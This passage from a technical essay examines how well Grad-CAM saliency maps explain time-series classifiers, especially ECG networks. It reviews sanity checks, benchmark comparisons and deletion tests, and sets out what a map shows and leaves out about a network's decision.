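A map should change if the network forgets what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in three ways:

- They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the map with the original at each stage.
- They randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.
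- They shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained one.

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed.

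Grad-CAM passed, but that result depended partly on the measure. On a large ImageNet network, its maps were among the least changed by one index of visual similarity, along with those of the two methods that failed. This may be only because smooth, coarse maps score as similar on such an index. Löffler and colleagues use the same index in their version of the test for time series, so a poor result there needs checking with a second measure.

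For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the correlation between the original signed map and the signed maps from random class weights is guaranteed to average zero over many draws, whatever the data and however poor the original map. This is because opposite sets of weights are equally likely and give opposite correlations. In the four-position example, replacing the class weights (2, −1) with the random weights (1, 0.5) gives the map (0.125, 0.625, 1, 0.25), which still peaks at position 3 and has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the original. The weights (−1, −0.5) are just as likely, and they reverse every sign in that map and give a correlation of −0.8.

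The absolute value of the correlation is more informative. If it stays high, most filters respond at the same place, perhaps the QRS complex. Random weights would highlight that place too, so colour there is weak evidence of what the network learned.

A method can also fail a sanity check because of the data. When a picture has only one object, or a recording only one heartbeat, the maps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight it because nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

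*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It is far from sufficient, because a correct map reversed in time depends on the weights just as much and so also passes, even though it puts the evidence in the wrong place. Grad-CAM passed the test, yet in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment it highlighted parts of images that the network could not use.

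### A minimum set of checks

Löffler and colleagues found that six quality measures, including versions of all three tests, were almost uncorrelated, so a map that does well on one test may still do badly on the others. All three tests also need deliberately wrong maps as controls.

A random map, which gives every time step a random score, sets the chance level, but it is much rougher than a Grad-CAM map, which affects deletion tests. A shifted map is a fairer comparison. It is the real map moved along the time axis, with the scores that fall off one end reattached at the other, so it is just as smooth and has the same peaks, but in the wrong place. A 100-step series has only 99 such shifts, so one can try all of them except the small ones that still overlap the original peak.

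A third control scores each time step by how far the signal is from its mean, without using the network. If it does as well as Grad-CAM on planted patterns, the patterns are too conspicuous to test whether the Grad-CAM map is right.

With these controls, a reasonable minimum is:

1. Plant patterns in series of the same length as the real ones, and train the same network design on them. Confirm that accuracy falls to chance without the pattern. Report mass accuracy and the area under the curve for each class, next to the three controls.
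2. On the real network, classify a fully replaced series to find its default class. Then delete the highest-scored steps using two different replacements, and compare the fall with those for the lowest-scored steps, the random map and the shifted map. Report each class separately.
3. Randomise the output layer at least 20 times, then the whole network, and report the size of the correlation with the original signed map.

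The third check is worth doing first because it takes only minutes, and a map that doesn't depend on the network's weights needs no further testing. If the maps do well on the planted patterns but deletion fails for one class, the first thing to suspect is the replacement used for the deleted parts. If deletion fails for every class under both replacements, and the shifted maps do as well as the real ones, the maps should not be used to explain that network. HiResCAM or an earlier layer may do better, but the resulting maps need the same checks.

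## How Grad-CAM has compared with other methods on time series

Published comparisons rank Grad-CAM anywhere from first to last. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measured success, and the wide spread in one set of scores may be due more to the scoring code than to the maps.

### Finding planted patterns

The largest recent comparison is in *TimeSliver*, which Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues published in January 2026. Their method, also called TimeSliver, is a network that cuts a series into short segments and adds up the segments' contributions before a single linear layer, which makes each segment's share easy to calculate. They compared it with twelve other methods and applied most of these, including Grad-CAM, to a one-dimensional convolutional network.

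They used four synthetic datasets with patterns at known places:

- **Frequencies:** two of six variables each contain a 100-step sine wave, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60.
- **Trends, one variable:** the class depends on whether each of two short stretches rises or falls.
- **Trends, four variables:** the same task with more variables.
- **Low variance:** the class depends on a stretch of unusually low variance in one of two variables.

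The convolutional network classified 93% of the series correctly in the frequency task and all of the series in the other tasks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Frequencies | Trends, one variable | Trends, four variables | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
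| DeepLift | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

DeepLift compares the network's internal values for a series with those for a baseline series and passes the difference in output back to the input. Grad-SAM explains a transformer by multiplying its attention weights by their gradients.

Grad-CAM beat random scores on all four datasets and Integrated Gradients on three. But its results are suspiciously close to 0.5 on Baer and colleagues' scale, where chance is 0 and a perfect map is 1. They convert to 0.45, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and a blank map gets exactly 0.5 if the code joins the points of the curve with straight lines. Grad-SAM, which explains a different network, gets similar scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50.

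Grad-CAM's maps may therefore have been blank or nearly blank on at least three of the datasets. Random scores would still give a chance-level result because they have no ties. The match could be a coincidence, but until someone scores a blank map with the same code, 0.61 against 0.23 is weak evidence that Grad-CAM found the patterns.

The appendix to *TimeSliver* doesn't describe the convolutional network's head or name the layer used for Grad-CAM, but the parameter counts it lists rule out an ordinary flattened head. The network has 42,058 parameters for FordA, which has 500 time steps and two classes, and 42,076 for the one-variable trends, which have 200 time steps and four classes. The two extra classes account for the difference of 18, with eight weights and one bias each, and the counts for the other synthetic datasets fit the same rule. The longer series adds no weights, whereas a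 flattened head would need more for every additional position.

So the network must reduce the time axis to a fixed size before its final layer, probably by average or maximum pooling, but the counts don't show which.

An older benchmark was more favourable to this family of methods. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Time Series Data*, Frick, Glüge and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on synthetic series in which a square wave identifies the class. Their network had three blocks, each with two convolutions and a max-pooling layer, followed by one fully connected layer. They measured the share of the total score inside the square wave (relevance mass accuracy) and the share of the square wave that the map missed.

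Grad-CAM++ came first on both measures, with Grad-CAM slightly behind. Occlusion was next, followed by a group that included Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The plain gradient came last. Frick and colleagues present the scores only as bar charts, so the exact differences between scores are unclear.

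Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. This does little harm when a series contains one obvious pattern and hardly any evidence for another class, but real heartbeats fit that description less well.

Frick and colleagues also built a dataset on which Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion all failed. The signal had a constant background and dropped to zero inside the pattern. Where the input is zero, a filter's output is also zero apart from the effect of its biases, so multiplying it by any map weight still gives about zero. Occlusion failed because it replaced zeros with zeros.

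The same problem could affect an ECG classifier that recognises atrial fibrillation by a missing P wave. If the signal is flat and close to zero where the P wave should be, Grad-CAM may not highlight that stretch even though the classifier relies on its flatness.

### Retraining on the highest-scored steps

For real recordings, Pandey and colleagues kept the time steps with the highest scores and set the others to zero in both the training and test series. They then trained new networks on these series, and repeated the process with larger shares of the steps, up to 100%. They used four architectures and reported the area under the accuracy curve, which is the average accuracy over all shares.

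The recordings were EEGs labelled by sleep stage, engine noise from FordA, and animal sounds. The last row below shows the mean accuracy of the same four architectures on complete series, calculated from the appendix.

| Steps kept according to | EEG | FordA | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 62.7% | 73.9% | 67.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 67.2% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.2% | 93.7% | 63.7% |
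| TimeSliver | 84.0% | 93.9% | 74.3% |
| Nothing removed | 73% | 89% | 80% |

Integrated Gradients performed much better than Grad-CAM on EEG and FordA, and about as well as TimeSliver. But the new networks were more accurate with steps missing than with complete series. Pandey and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the EEGs dropped sharply when every step was restored, and took this as a sign that some segments count against the correct class.

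A less welcome explanation is that the choice of steps reveals the predicted class. Suppose a linear network adds up four contributions to class A. For one series the contributions are 3, −2, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, and the network predicts class A. For another they are −3, 2, −1 and 1, which sum to −1, and it predicts class B. Keeping only the two steps in each series that most support its predicted class changes the sums to 4 and −4. The gap between them grows from 2 to 8 because the selection removes every contribution that counted against the prediction.

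Integrated Gradients can do this because it scores every time step separately. Grad-CAM usually can't, because neighbouring steps get similar scores and the test keeps or removes them together. The test therefore favours methods with fine resolution, largely regardless of how well they locate evidence. This probably accounts for part of the 16-point gap on EEG, though the published results don't show how much.

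The same caution applies to Grad-CAM's lead over random scores, because any smooth map leaves whole stretches of signal intact, and these are easier to classify than isolated time steps. A Grad-CAM map shifted in time would have been a fairer control because it is equally smooth.

On the animal sounds, Integrated Gradients did worse than random scores. It gives each time step 40 scores, one per variable, and positive and negative scores may have cancelled when they were combined into one. The test set also had only 60 recordings, so classifying one differently changes a network's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

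Pandey and colleagues also tested evidence against a class. They set the 2% of time steps with the most negative scores to zero and measured how far the predicted class's score rose:

| Steps removed according to | EEG | FordA | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| TimeSliver | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

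The standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.27, so most of these differences are small by comparison. *TimeSliver* doesn't explain where Grad-CAM's negative scores came from, but it used Captum, so they were probably the negative values of the signed map.

TimeSliver had the best or joint-best result in every column of all three tables, but its inventors ran the comparison. Its maps explain its own network rather than the convolutional one, and it can't be applied to an existing classifier, so the results don't show that it is better at explaining one.

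### Deleting the highest-scored steps

Löffler and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) compared nine methods in 729 experiments and found that none was consistently the best. For classification, they used six public datasets and two convolutional networks, a version of the FCN and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) with shortcut connections.

In a test that replaced the highest-scored time steps individually, Grad-CAM did best and Integrated Gradients did worse than average. Grad-CAM scored relatively poorly in a second test, which replaced one connected stretch around the map's peak. This is surprising because the second test should favour Grad-CAM.

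Löffler and colleagues suspect that the important features in many series don't form a single cluster. Engine noise, for example, may contain evidence throughout, so removing one stretch leaves plenty elsewhere. The individual test replaced up to 20% of the values. Because a Grad-CAM map is smooth, its top 20% probably forms several unbroken blocks, and replacing them could erase several whole features. A method with scattered peaks would leave parts of each feature in place.

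Even so, random maps did fairly well on the individual test. For the TCN on FordB, Löffler and colleagues report a score of 0.57 for random maps and warn that the other methods' scores may not be entirely reliable.

They also compared each map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely one, and Grad-CAM's maps differed the most. The design of their FCN may at least partly explain this. It ends with global max pooling followed directly by softmax, so the last convolutional layer must have one feature map per class. At that layer, Grad-CAM returns the chosen class's own feature map, rescaled and rectified, so the maps for two classes are unrelated.

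A robust map changes little when a little noise is added to the series. Grad-CAM, LRP and Kernel SHAP were relatively stable in this respect, while the plain gradient and LIME were less stable. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on masked inputs, and LIME similarly fits a simple model to altered copies of the input.

Grad-CAM's most impressive result was on a different task, in which a network called U-Time labels every time step in recordings from an electric screwdriver. Grad-CAM's maps matched the labelled segments almost perfectly, while the other methods' maps matched them only marginally. But the score measures recall, meaning how much of a labelled segment has both high map values and the right prediction. It doesn't penalise high values outside the segment, so it favours broad maps. A map with the same positive value everywhere would score as well as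 the network's predictions allow.

Grad-CAM scored lowest in the newest deletion study, *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (Saleh and Tabatabaei, 2026), which classified movements from the positions of 25 joints. Saleh and Tabatabaei removed the highest-scored combinations of joint and time step and measured how quickly the network lost confidence. On their measure, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.82, SHAP 0.89 and their own method, T-SHAP, 0.91. T-SHAP averages SHAP scores over neighbouring time steps.

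The comparison has a serious problem because the main classifier is a single LSTM layer, which has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. Saleh and Tabatabaei write in one place that they applied Grad-CAM to a separate convolutional network, but in another that they evaluated every method on identical predictions. If they used a separate network, the relevant comparison may be with SHAP's score of 0.80 on their one-dimensional convolutional baseline. Grad-CAM's 0.82 would then be slightly better than SHAP's score on the same type of network, which is the opposite of the headline result.

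The test also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because a one-dimensional map can't rank a knee above an elbow at the same time step. Replacing a joint's coordinates with zero moves the joint to the hip, which the preprocessing places at zero. The resulting posture is impossible, so the network's output may change because of the distortion as well as the missing evidence.

The 0.02 advantage of T-SHAP over SHAP is also doubtful, because more smoothing didn't steadily improve the score. The score was 0.89 without averaging, 0.85 with averaging over three time steps, 0.91 over five and 0.93 over seven.

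*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested twelve methods on a one-dimensional version of AlexNet and also found no overall winner. It has no result for Grad-CAM because it left out methods that require the user to choose an internal layer, but it is still useful for judging the alternatives to Grad-CAM.

One test started from a series of zeros and added the original values back in order of importance, without retraining the network. On FordA, Integrated Gradients needed 70% of the values to restore 90% of the predictions, while occlusion needed 43%. On a set of hand gestures, Integrated Gradients needed 12% and occlusion 33%. Integrated Gradients did poorly on FordA in this test but very well on it in *TimeSliver*. The two studies used different networks and different tests. *TimeSliver* retrained its network, and retraining lets a network get used to isolated values surrounded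 by zeros.

The original Grad-CAM paper included a simpler comparison on 2,510 photographs, which correlated each method's map with the changes in class score when patches of the image were covered. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Even 0.254 is a weak correlation, and a result on photographs is little evidence of how the methods compare on one-dimensional networks.

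### Why the rankings disagree

| Comparison | Head of the network | Test | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeSliver*, synthetic | Fixed size, details not given | Area under precision-recall curve | Middle, possibly from blank maps |
| *TimeSliver*, EEG and FordA | Not given | Retraining, with zeros in the gaps | Above random, far below Integrated Gradients |
| Frick and colleagues | One fully connected layer | Share of score inside the pattern | Just behind Grad-CAM++ |
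| Löffler and colleagues, single steps | Global pooling (maximum in the FCN) | Deletion, with averages in the gaps | Best |
| Löffler and colleagues, one stretch | The same | Deletion, with averages in the gaps | Relatively low |
| Saleh and Tabatabaei | Unclear | Deletion, with zeros in the gaps | Last of three |

The choice of test alone can change the ranking. Löffler and colleagues used the same networks and maps for both deletion tests, yet Grad-CAM led in one and did poorly in the other.

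Resolution explains many of the remaining differences. Grad-CAM does well when the pattern is a solid block and the measure scores how well the map covers it, as in the square-wave and screwdriver tests, but badly when the measure ranks individual values or separate joints. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of aircraft faults, describes Grad-CAM as smoother, more stable and better at localisation than the input gradient. That fits the square-wave results, but a smooth map can also hide a short event.

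The replacement value can also favour a method. Löffler and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients against a baseline of zeros but filled the gaps with the dataset average at each time step, so the test didn't match the kind of removal the scores measured. *TimeSliver* filled the gaps with zeros, which are also Captum's default baseline for Integrated Gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because FordA's average at each time step is probably close to zero.

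The head and the layer are harder to assess, because few studies report both. None of these comparisons included HiResCAM, so they can't show how much of Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient and how much from coarse positions. *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort* (2025) notes that the interpretation of a Grad-CAM map depends heavily on the layer, whereas Integrated Gradients passes through the whole model. A poor result for Grad-CAM may therefore apply only to the layer the study used.

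The ranking of methods can also depend on the type of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested thirteen methods on eight image networks, using the same data and the same five measures. The rankings from a convolutional network did not fully hold for transformers, and no method was best on every measure. In the time-series study by Löffler and colleagues, the dataset mattered much more than the network. Switching between the FCN and the TCN made little difference, perhaps because both are convolutional networks with global pooling.

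Training settings also affected the deletion scores. A small amount of dropout improved the single-step scores more than weight decay did, even when the networks were about equally accurate. On the Ford datasets, weight decay improved the scores for deleting a whole stretch. A ranking from a published benchmark may therefore not hold for a retrained version of the same network.

The best evidence for choosing a method is a small comparison on the network it will be used on, with a blank map added to the usual controls. The comparison should include at least one method that doesn't use gradients. *LiteInception* includes occlusion as an independent check on three gradient-based methods. Methods can also be used for different purposes. The EEG study of depression, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, uses Grad-CAM to find the relevant stretch of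 time and gradient times input to find the relevant electrodes.

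## What a map says about a decision and what it leaves out

If a Grad-CAM map highlights the QRS complex, the network's arithmetic supports the conclusion that the network used the QRS complex, but only in some architectures. Experiments are needed to test whether a different QRS complex would have led to a different answer, whether the rest of the heartbeat mattered, and whether the network treats every heartbeat this way. Readers tend to assume from the map alone that the answer would have changed and that the rest of the heartbeat did not matter, and many also assume that the network treats every heartbeat the same way.

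### Two ECG studies of the same question

Cardiologists can barely tell a person's sex from an ECG, but neural networks do it well, so a map showing where the difference lies would be informative. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained a network on ECGs from 8,939 Danish adults and tested it on 6,667 others. Each input was a median beat, a 1.2-second summary of all the beats in a ten-second recording. The network got the sex right 89% of the time. In the eight Grad-CAM maps they show, the strongest colour is on the QRS complex, particularly the downslope of its tall peak, the R wave.

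They then replaced one wave at a time with a straight line and ran the network again. They did the same for networks that measure properties of the heartbeat, such as the heart rate:

| Replaced with a straight line | Sex predicted correctly | Average error in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.8% | 1.6 |
| P wave | 87.5% | 2.9 |
| QRS complex | 62.4% | 3.6 |
| T wave (follows the QRS complex) | 79.8% | 4.8 |

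They also gave measurements of the QRS complex to a logistic regression, a much simpler model. It was right 69% of the time when given only the duration of the complex, and 73% when also given the heights and timings of the R wave and the dip after it.

The replacement test supports the map's highlighting of the QRS complex. The evidence for the downslope is weaker, because nobody altered the downslope on its own and the four-point gain came from several measurements together. The logistic regression was 16 points less accurate than the network, so most of what the network had learned remains unidentified.

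In 2023 Storås and colleagues, a team that included six of the same people, returned to the question with a different network. It had learned to tell real ECGs from artificial ones, and they retrained it on 5,000 recordings to predict sex. Its input was the whole ten-second recording instead of a median beat. It classified 74% of the 2,203 test recordings correctly, with 80% accuracy on normal ECGs and 71% on those with signs of a heart attack.

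Storås and colleagues made 919 maps, all for recordings that the network had classified correctly. Of the women's maps, 93.3% were dark blue, meaning low scores throughout, compared with 60% of the men's. Two practising physicians, who did not know each person's sex, then examined 15 maps of normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty. Neither could find a waveform that the colour consistently marked. They had expected the same part of every QRS complex to be highlighted, but most maps showed no such pattern. The physicians trusted the network less afterwards, and asked for its probabilities and for details of the dataset. The researchers concluded that the maps were not useful in the clinic.

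The network's design could explain much of this. Its last convolutional layer has only five positions, so the maps came from the layer before. In the public code for the original network, which also ends with five positions, that earlier layer has 19 positions. These are 256 time steps apart, or about two per heartbeat, and each covers up to 2,281 time steps, or 4.6 seconds. A map this coarse could not have marked the downslope of every R wave, whatever the network had learned.

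The code also shifts the feature maps by a small random amount after most layers. These shifts are meant for training, but the code has no switch to turn them off during prediction. If they were still active when the team made the Grad-CAM maps, they could have displaced features by up to 188 time steps, nearly 0.4 seconds. The head also flattens the feature maps, so averaging the gradient may have distorted the scores further.

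The dark maps may also have a technical cause. The original network has a single output, and Storås and colleagues print a single probability for each ECG. With one output, a ReLU on the final map tends to blank the maps of the class coded as 0. Storås and colleagues used a modified version of pytorch-grad-cam, which normally applies that ReLU. If they kept the ReLU and coded women as 0, most women's maps would be dark. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the men's maps were dark too.

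The physicians suggested that the network had learned male patterns and predicted "female" when it detected none. A signed map would help test this. Clearly negative scores would suggest that the ReLU had removed evidence for "female", while scores near zero would fit the physicians' suggestion.

The study is good evidence that these maps failed the doctors who looked at them, but weak evidence about Grad-CAM in general. Nor was the loss of trust necessarily a bad result, since the network was wrong about a quarter of the time and nobody could say what it was using. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, went on to compare several methods. They found that the highlighted areas varied substantially between methods and tasks, according to Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal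 or noise?*

### What the network used

When the scores are exact shares of the class score, the network did use the features at a high-scoring position. This is the case for Grad-CAM with global average pooling and one linear layer, and for HiResCAM with a flattened head and one linear layer. With other heads, the simplest check is zeroing the features at that position and seeing whether the class score changes.

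It is less certain which time steps the network used. Hicks and colleagues' network has two short convolutions followed by sixteen with filters of length 50, so its receptive field is at least 1 + 7 + 2 + 16 × 49 = 794 time steps, longer than the 600 in a median beat. A score drawn over the R wave could therefore depend partly on the P wave or the T wave. Nearby time steps probably have the most influence, but for this network the replacement test is better evidence than the map's colour.

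A stretch can also contribute to the output without helping to tell one series from another. Suppose some position adds 2 to the WPW score in every heartbeat, normal or not, and the bias subtracts 2. The map will correctly highlight that position every time, although it never affects which class the network predicts.

Something like this may have happened when Hicks and colleagues trained a network to measure the PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Their maps also highlighted the T wave, which is not part of that interval. Replacing the T wave raised the average error only from 2.7 to 3.8 milliseconds, while replacing the P wave raised it to 33. They suspect that the network needs an overview of the beat before it can measure one part. A constant contribution from the T wave would produce the same highlighting. Subtracting the average map of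 many aligned beats would remove that contribution.

### Whether a change would alter the decision

In the four-position example, zeroing the features at position 3 lowers the WPW score from 2.5 to 0.5. The score for the normal class is 0, so the network still predicts WPW, with a probability of 62%. Keeping only the features at position 3 returns the WPW score to 2.5. Position 3 is therefore sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Zeroing positions 2 and 3 together lowers the WPW score to −0.25, which changes the prediction to normal.

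Whether replacing part of the series changes the predicted class depends on the map, the winning class's margin over the others, and whether other parts of the series carry the same information. Hicks and colleagues' network could estimate heart rate from one median beat, and no single wave was essential to the estimate. Even after the most damaging replacement, its error was 4.8 beats per minute, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the average rate.

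Published descriptions often ignore these distinctions. *CoAt-Mixer*, the study of an enlarged left ventricle, describes the red area as the part the model "viewed as necessary in making the final decision". "Necessary" implies that the answer would have been different without that part. Two months earlier, the same group had used a milder phrase about networks that predict age, sex and body mass index. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) says that the red-to-yellow area "significantly impacted the CNN's decision", which implies a measurable effect but not that the answer would change.

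Neither paper reports removing the highlighted area to test its effect. Ryu and colleagues describe the maps more accurately in their discussion than in their methods section. In the discussion, they call the maps indirect evidence that the network used the major waves and say the maps could not reveal which features it used.

In an ordinary one-dimensional network, a Grad-CAM map from the final convolutional layer can't rank the leads of an electrocardiogram, although *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes Grad-CAM as giving "the most critical temporal segments and leads".

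Arends and colleagues tested how changing highlighted areas affects a network's performance. They trained 90 ECG networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and applied twelve attribution methods. They then replaced the highest-scored 30% of the data points with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. The networks' original AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. (AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) After the replacement, AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, to about 0.75 with most other methods, and only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

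This result is a reason not to assume that changing the highlighted stretch would change the network's answer. It is inconclusive about the maps, because this kind of test may favour methods with scattered peaks, such as SmoothGrad. Arends and colleagues report no random or shifted maps for comparison.

The earlier *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) was much more favourable, judging Grad-CAM the most appropriate of eleven methods for ECGs. Two of its three measures, a localisation score and the "pointing game", check whether a map highlights the expected part of the signal. A map can score well on both even if the network would give the same answer without that part.

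### Blank stretches

A blank stretch is even harder to interpret than a coloured one, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. With map weights of 0.5 for the ramp filter and −0.25 for the spike filter, a position with a ramp value of 2 and a spike value of 4 has a map value of 1 − 1 = 0. Zeroing all the features there would leave the WPW score unchanged, but editing the signal to remove only the spike would raise it by 1.

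The maps for the sex classifier highlighted the QRS complex, but replacing the T wave reduced accuracy by nine percentage points. Hicks and colleagues call this a minor influence, which is fair in comparison with the QRS complex. A reader who relied on the maps alone might have expected the T wave to have no influence.

A Grad-CAM map may leave out some of the evidence behind a decision. *CoAt-Mixer* combines the ECG with age, sex and ten measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, which enter through a second branch of the network. The AUROC was 0.836 with all inputs and 0.763 with the ECG alone. The Grad-CAM maps cover only the ECG branch, so they cannot show information from the other branch.

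To claim that a stretch of the input did not matter, one has to replace it and any other stretches that might carry the same information, and find that the output stays the same.

### A place, not a property

Suppose a map correctly highlights the T wave, and replacing the T wave changes the network's output. As Arends and colleagues point out, the network might be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends where the T wave ends. The map would look the same in all three cases.

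The problem is clearest when the evidence is spread over the whole series. Suppose two classes differ only in frequency. The fast class repeats 1, −1 and the slow class repeats 1, 1, −1, −1. The network has one filter for falls, (1, −1), and one for rises, (−1, 1), each followed by a ReLU. Both filters have a weight of 1 for the fast class, and the bias is −1.5.

| | Fast series | Slow series |
|---|---|---|
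| Signal | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 1, 1, −1, −1, … |
| Falls | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 0, … |
| Rises | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0, 0, 0, 2, … |
| Sum of the two feature maps | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, … |
| Score for the fast class | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The network separates the classes perfectly, yet the Grad-CAM map of the fast series is flat. The map is correct, because every position contributed equally, but it doesn't show that frequency was the reason. Min-max scaling would make the map worse by stretching any rounding errors over the whole colour range. A difference in the level of the whole signal can also produce a flat map.

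Scores per frequency suit such cases better. The virtual inspection layers mentioned in the first section provide them by converting input attributions from time to frequency. Grad-CAM's scores belong to a layer inside the network, so they can't be converted directly. A simple alternative is to filter one frequency band out of the input at a time and measure how far the class score falls.

Other properties are just as invisible:

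- **Slope:** a highlighted delta wave may have counted because of its gradual rise, its height or its early start.
- **Order:** if a class requires one event to come before another, a good map may highlight both events, exactly as it would if their order made no difference. (With global average pooling, the network can detect the order only if one receptive field covers both events.)
- **Combinations:** in the frequency task from *TimeSliver*, where the class depends on the sum of two frequencies, even a perfect map would highlight only the two sine waves, not the addition.

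The map can be blank when a network's decision depends on the absence of an event. Suppose a network scores atrial fibrillation with a bias of 1 and a class weight of −2 on a filter that detects P waves. If the filter's output is (0, 4, 0, 0), its mean is 1, the class score is −1 and the signed map is (0, −2, 0, 0). If there is no P wave, the class score is 1 and the map is blank, because the support for atrial fibrillation comes entirely from the bias. A network could instead learn a filter that responds to flat stretches, but its map would highlight every flat stretch, not only the one where the P wave should have been.

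Identifying a property means changing it while keeping everything else the same. For the delta wave, one could make the rise steeper without changing its height or its starting point, and then run the network again. For atrial fibrillation, one could add a P wave. Arends and colleagues place this kind of evidence one step above attribution maps in a scheme with six levels:

| Level | What the explanation provides |
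|---|---|
| 0 | Only the prediction |
| 1 | The part of the ECG that was important |
| 2 | How changes to the ECG would affect the prediction |
| 3 | A clinical name for the feature |
| 4 | The reason the feature supports the diagnosis |
| 5 | An expert's account that includes the patient's history and other evidence |

Generative models can help reach levels 2 and 3 by producing a realistic ECG with, for example, a different T wave or a longer PR interval. The results depend on the quality of the generator, as with the generated replacements in deletion tests. Even level 1 assumes that the highlighted part was important, which may not be true if the map hasn't been tested.

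### The same pattern in a different context

The meaning of a pattern may depend on the rest of the series. Suppose a spike is a warning sign at rest but harmless during exercise. A network could capture this difference by adding 2 to the "abnormal" score for a spike, subtracting 2 for signs of exercise elsewhere in the recording, and using a bias of −1. A spike at rest then scores 1 and a spike during exercise scores −1.

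The signed map correctly gives the spike the same score in both recordings, but a reader who looks only at the brightest spot will see the same evidence for opposite answers. The negative scores for exercise explain why the answers differ, and a ReLU would remove those scores.

If a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, a spike can count for the class in one context and against it in another only if a single receptive field covers both the spike and its context. A deeper network can combine the two, and the map's score at the spike may then change with the context, but the map still doesn't show which part of the context changed it.

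*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) presents an explanation method for such cases. The method first learns a set of short patterns and a summary of the whole series. It uses the summary to choose which occurrences of the patterns to test, then masks these segments in many combinations and records how the original classifier's output changes. A segment's score is its Shapley value, the average change in the output when that segment is unmasked.

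CoLaX was tested on four synthetic datasets with known evidence. On one of them, where the same pattern occurs in different contexts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.93 for CoLaX, 0.64 for its closest rival and 0.36 for Integrated Gradients. Giving each pattern the same weight in every series lowered the average over the four datasets from 0.89 to 0.64, so adapting to the context helped. On real ECGs, CoLaX had only a small advantage over its closest rival, 0.74 against 0.72, and was worse on two other measures.

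Zhang and colleagues explained the predictions of transformers and did not include Grad-CAM in their comparison, so their results don't show how well it would have done. Like a Grad-CAM map, their final output is one unsigned number per time step, so it shows where the relevant pattern was but not which context made it relevant. Placing the same pattern in several recordings tests the effect of context more directly.

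### From one map to the whole network

A map explains the network's decision on one series. Papers usually print a few maps, often chosen because the network was right and confident, and readers take them as typical. A claim about the network's general behaviour needs maps for a random sample of series, including some the network got wrong.

Averaging maps uses more of the data but can hide differences between cases. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* averages the maps for all ECGs with a given condition and lays the result over a representative ECG. Suppose half the maps are (2, 0) and the other half are (0, 2). The average is (1, 1), the same as if the model had used both places equally in every ECG. It is more informative to add up the signed scores for each wave in each recording and report how these sums vary across recordings. If the recordings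 are not aligned, averaging position by position also mixes different parts of the heartbeat.

Even a result that holds for every recording may change when the network is retrained. Arends and colleagues compared maps from networks that all classified well and differed only in their random starting weights. For most methods, the average correlation between maps was between 0.41 and 0.65. Grad-CAM was the most variable, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

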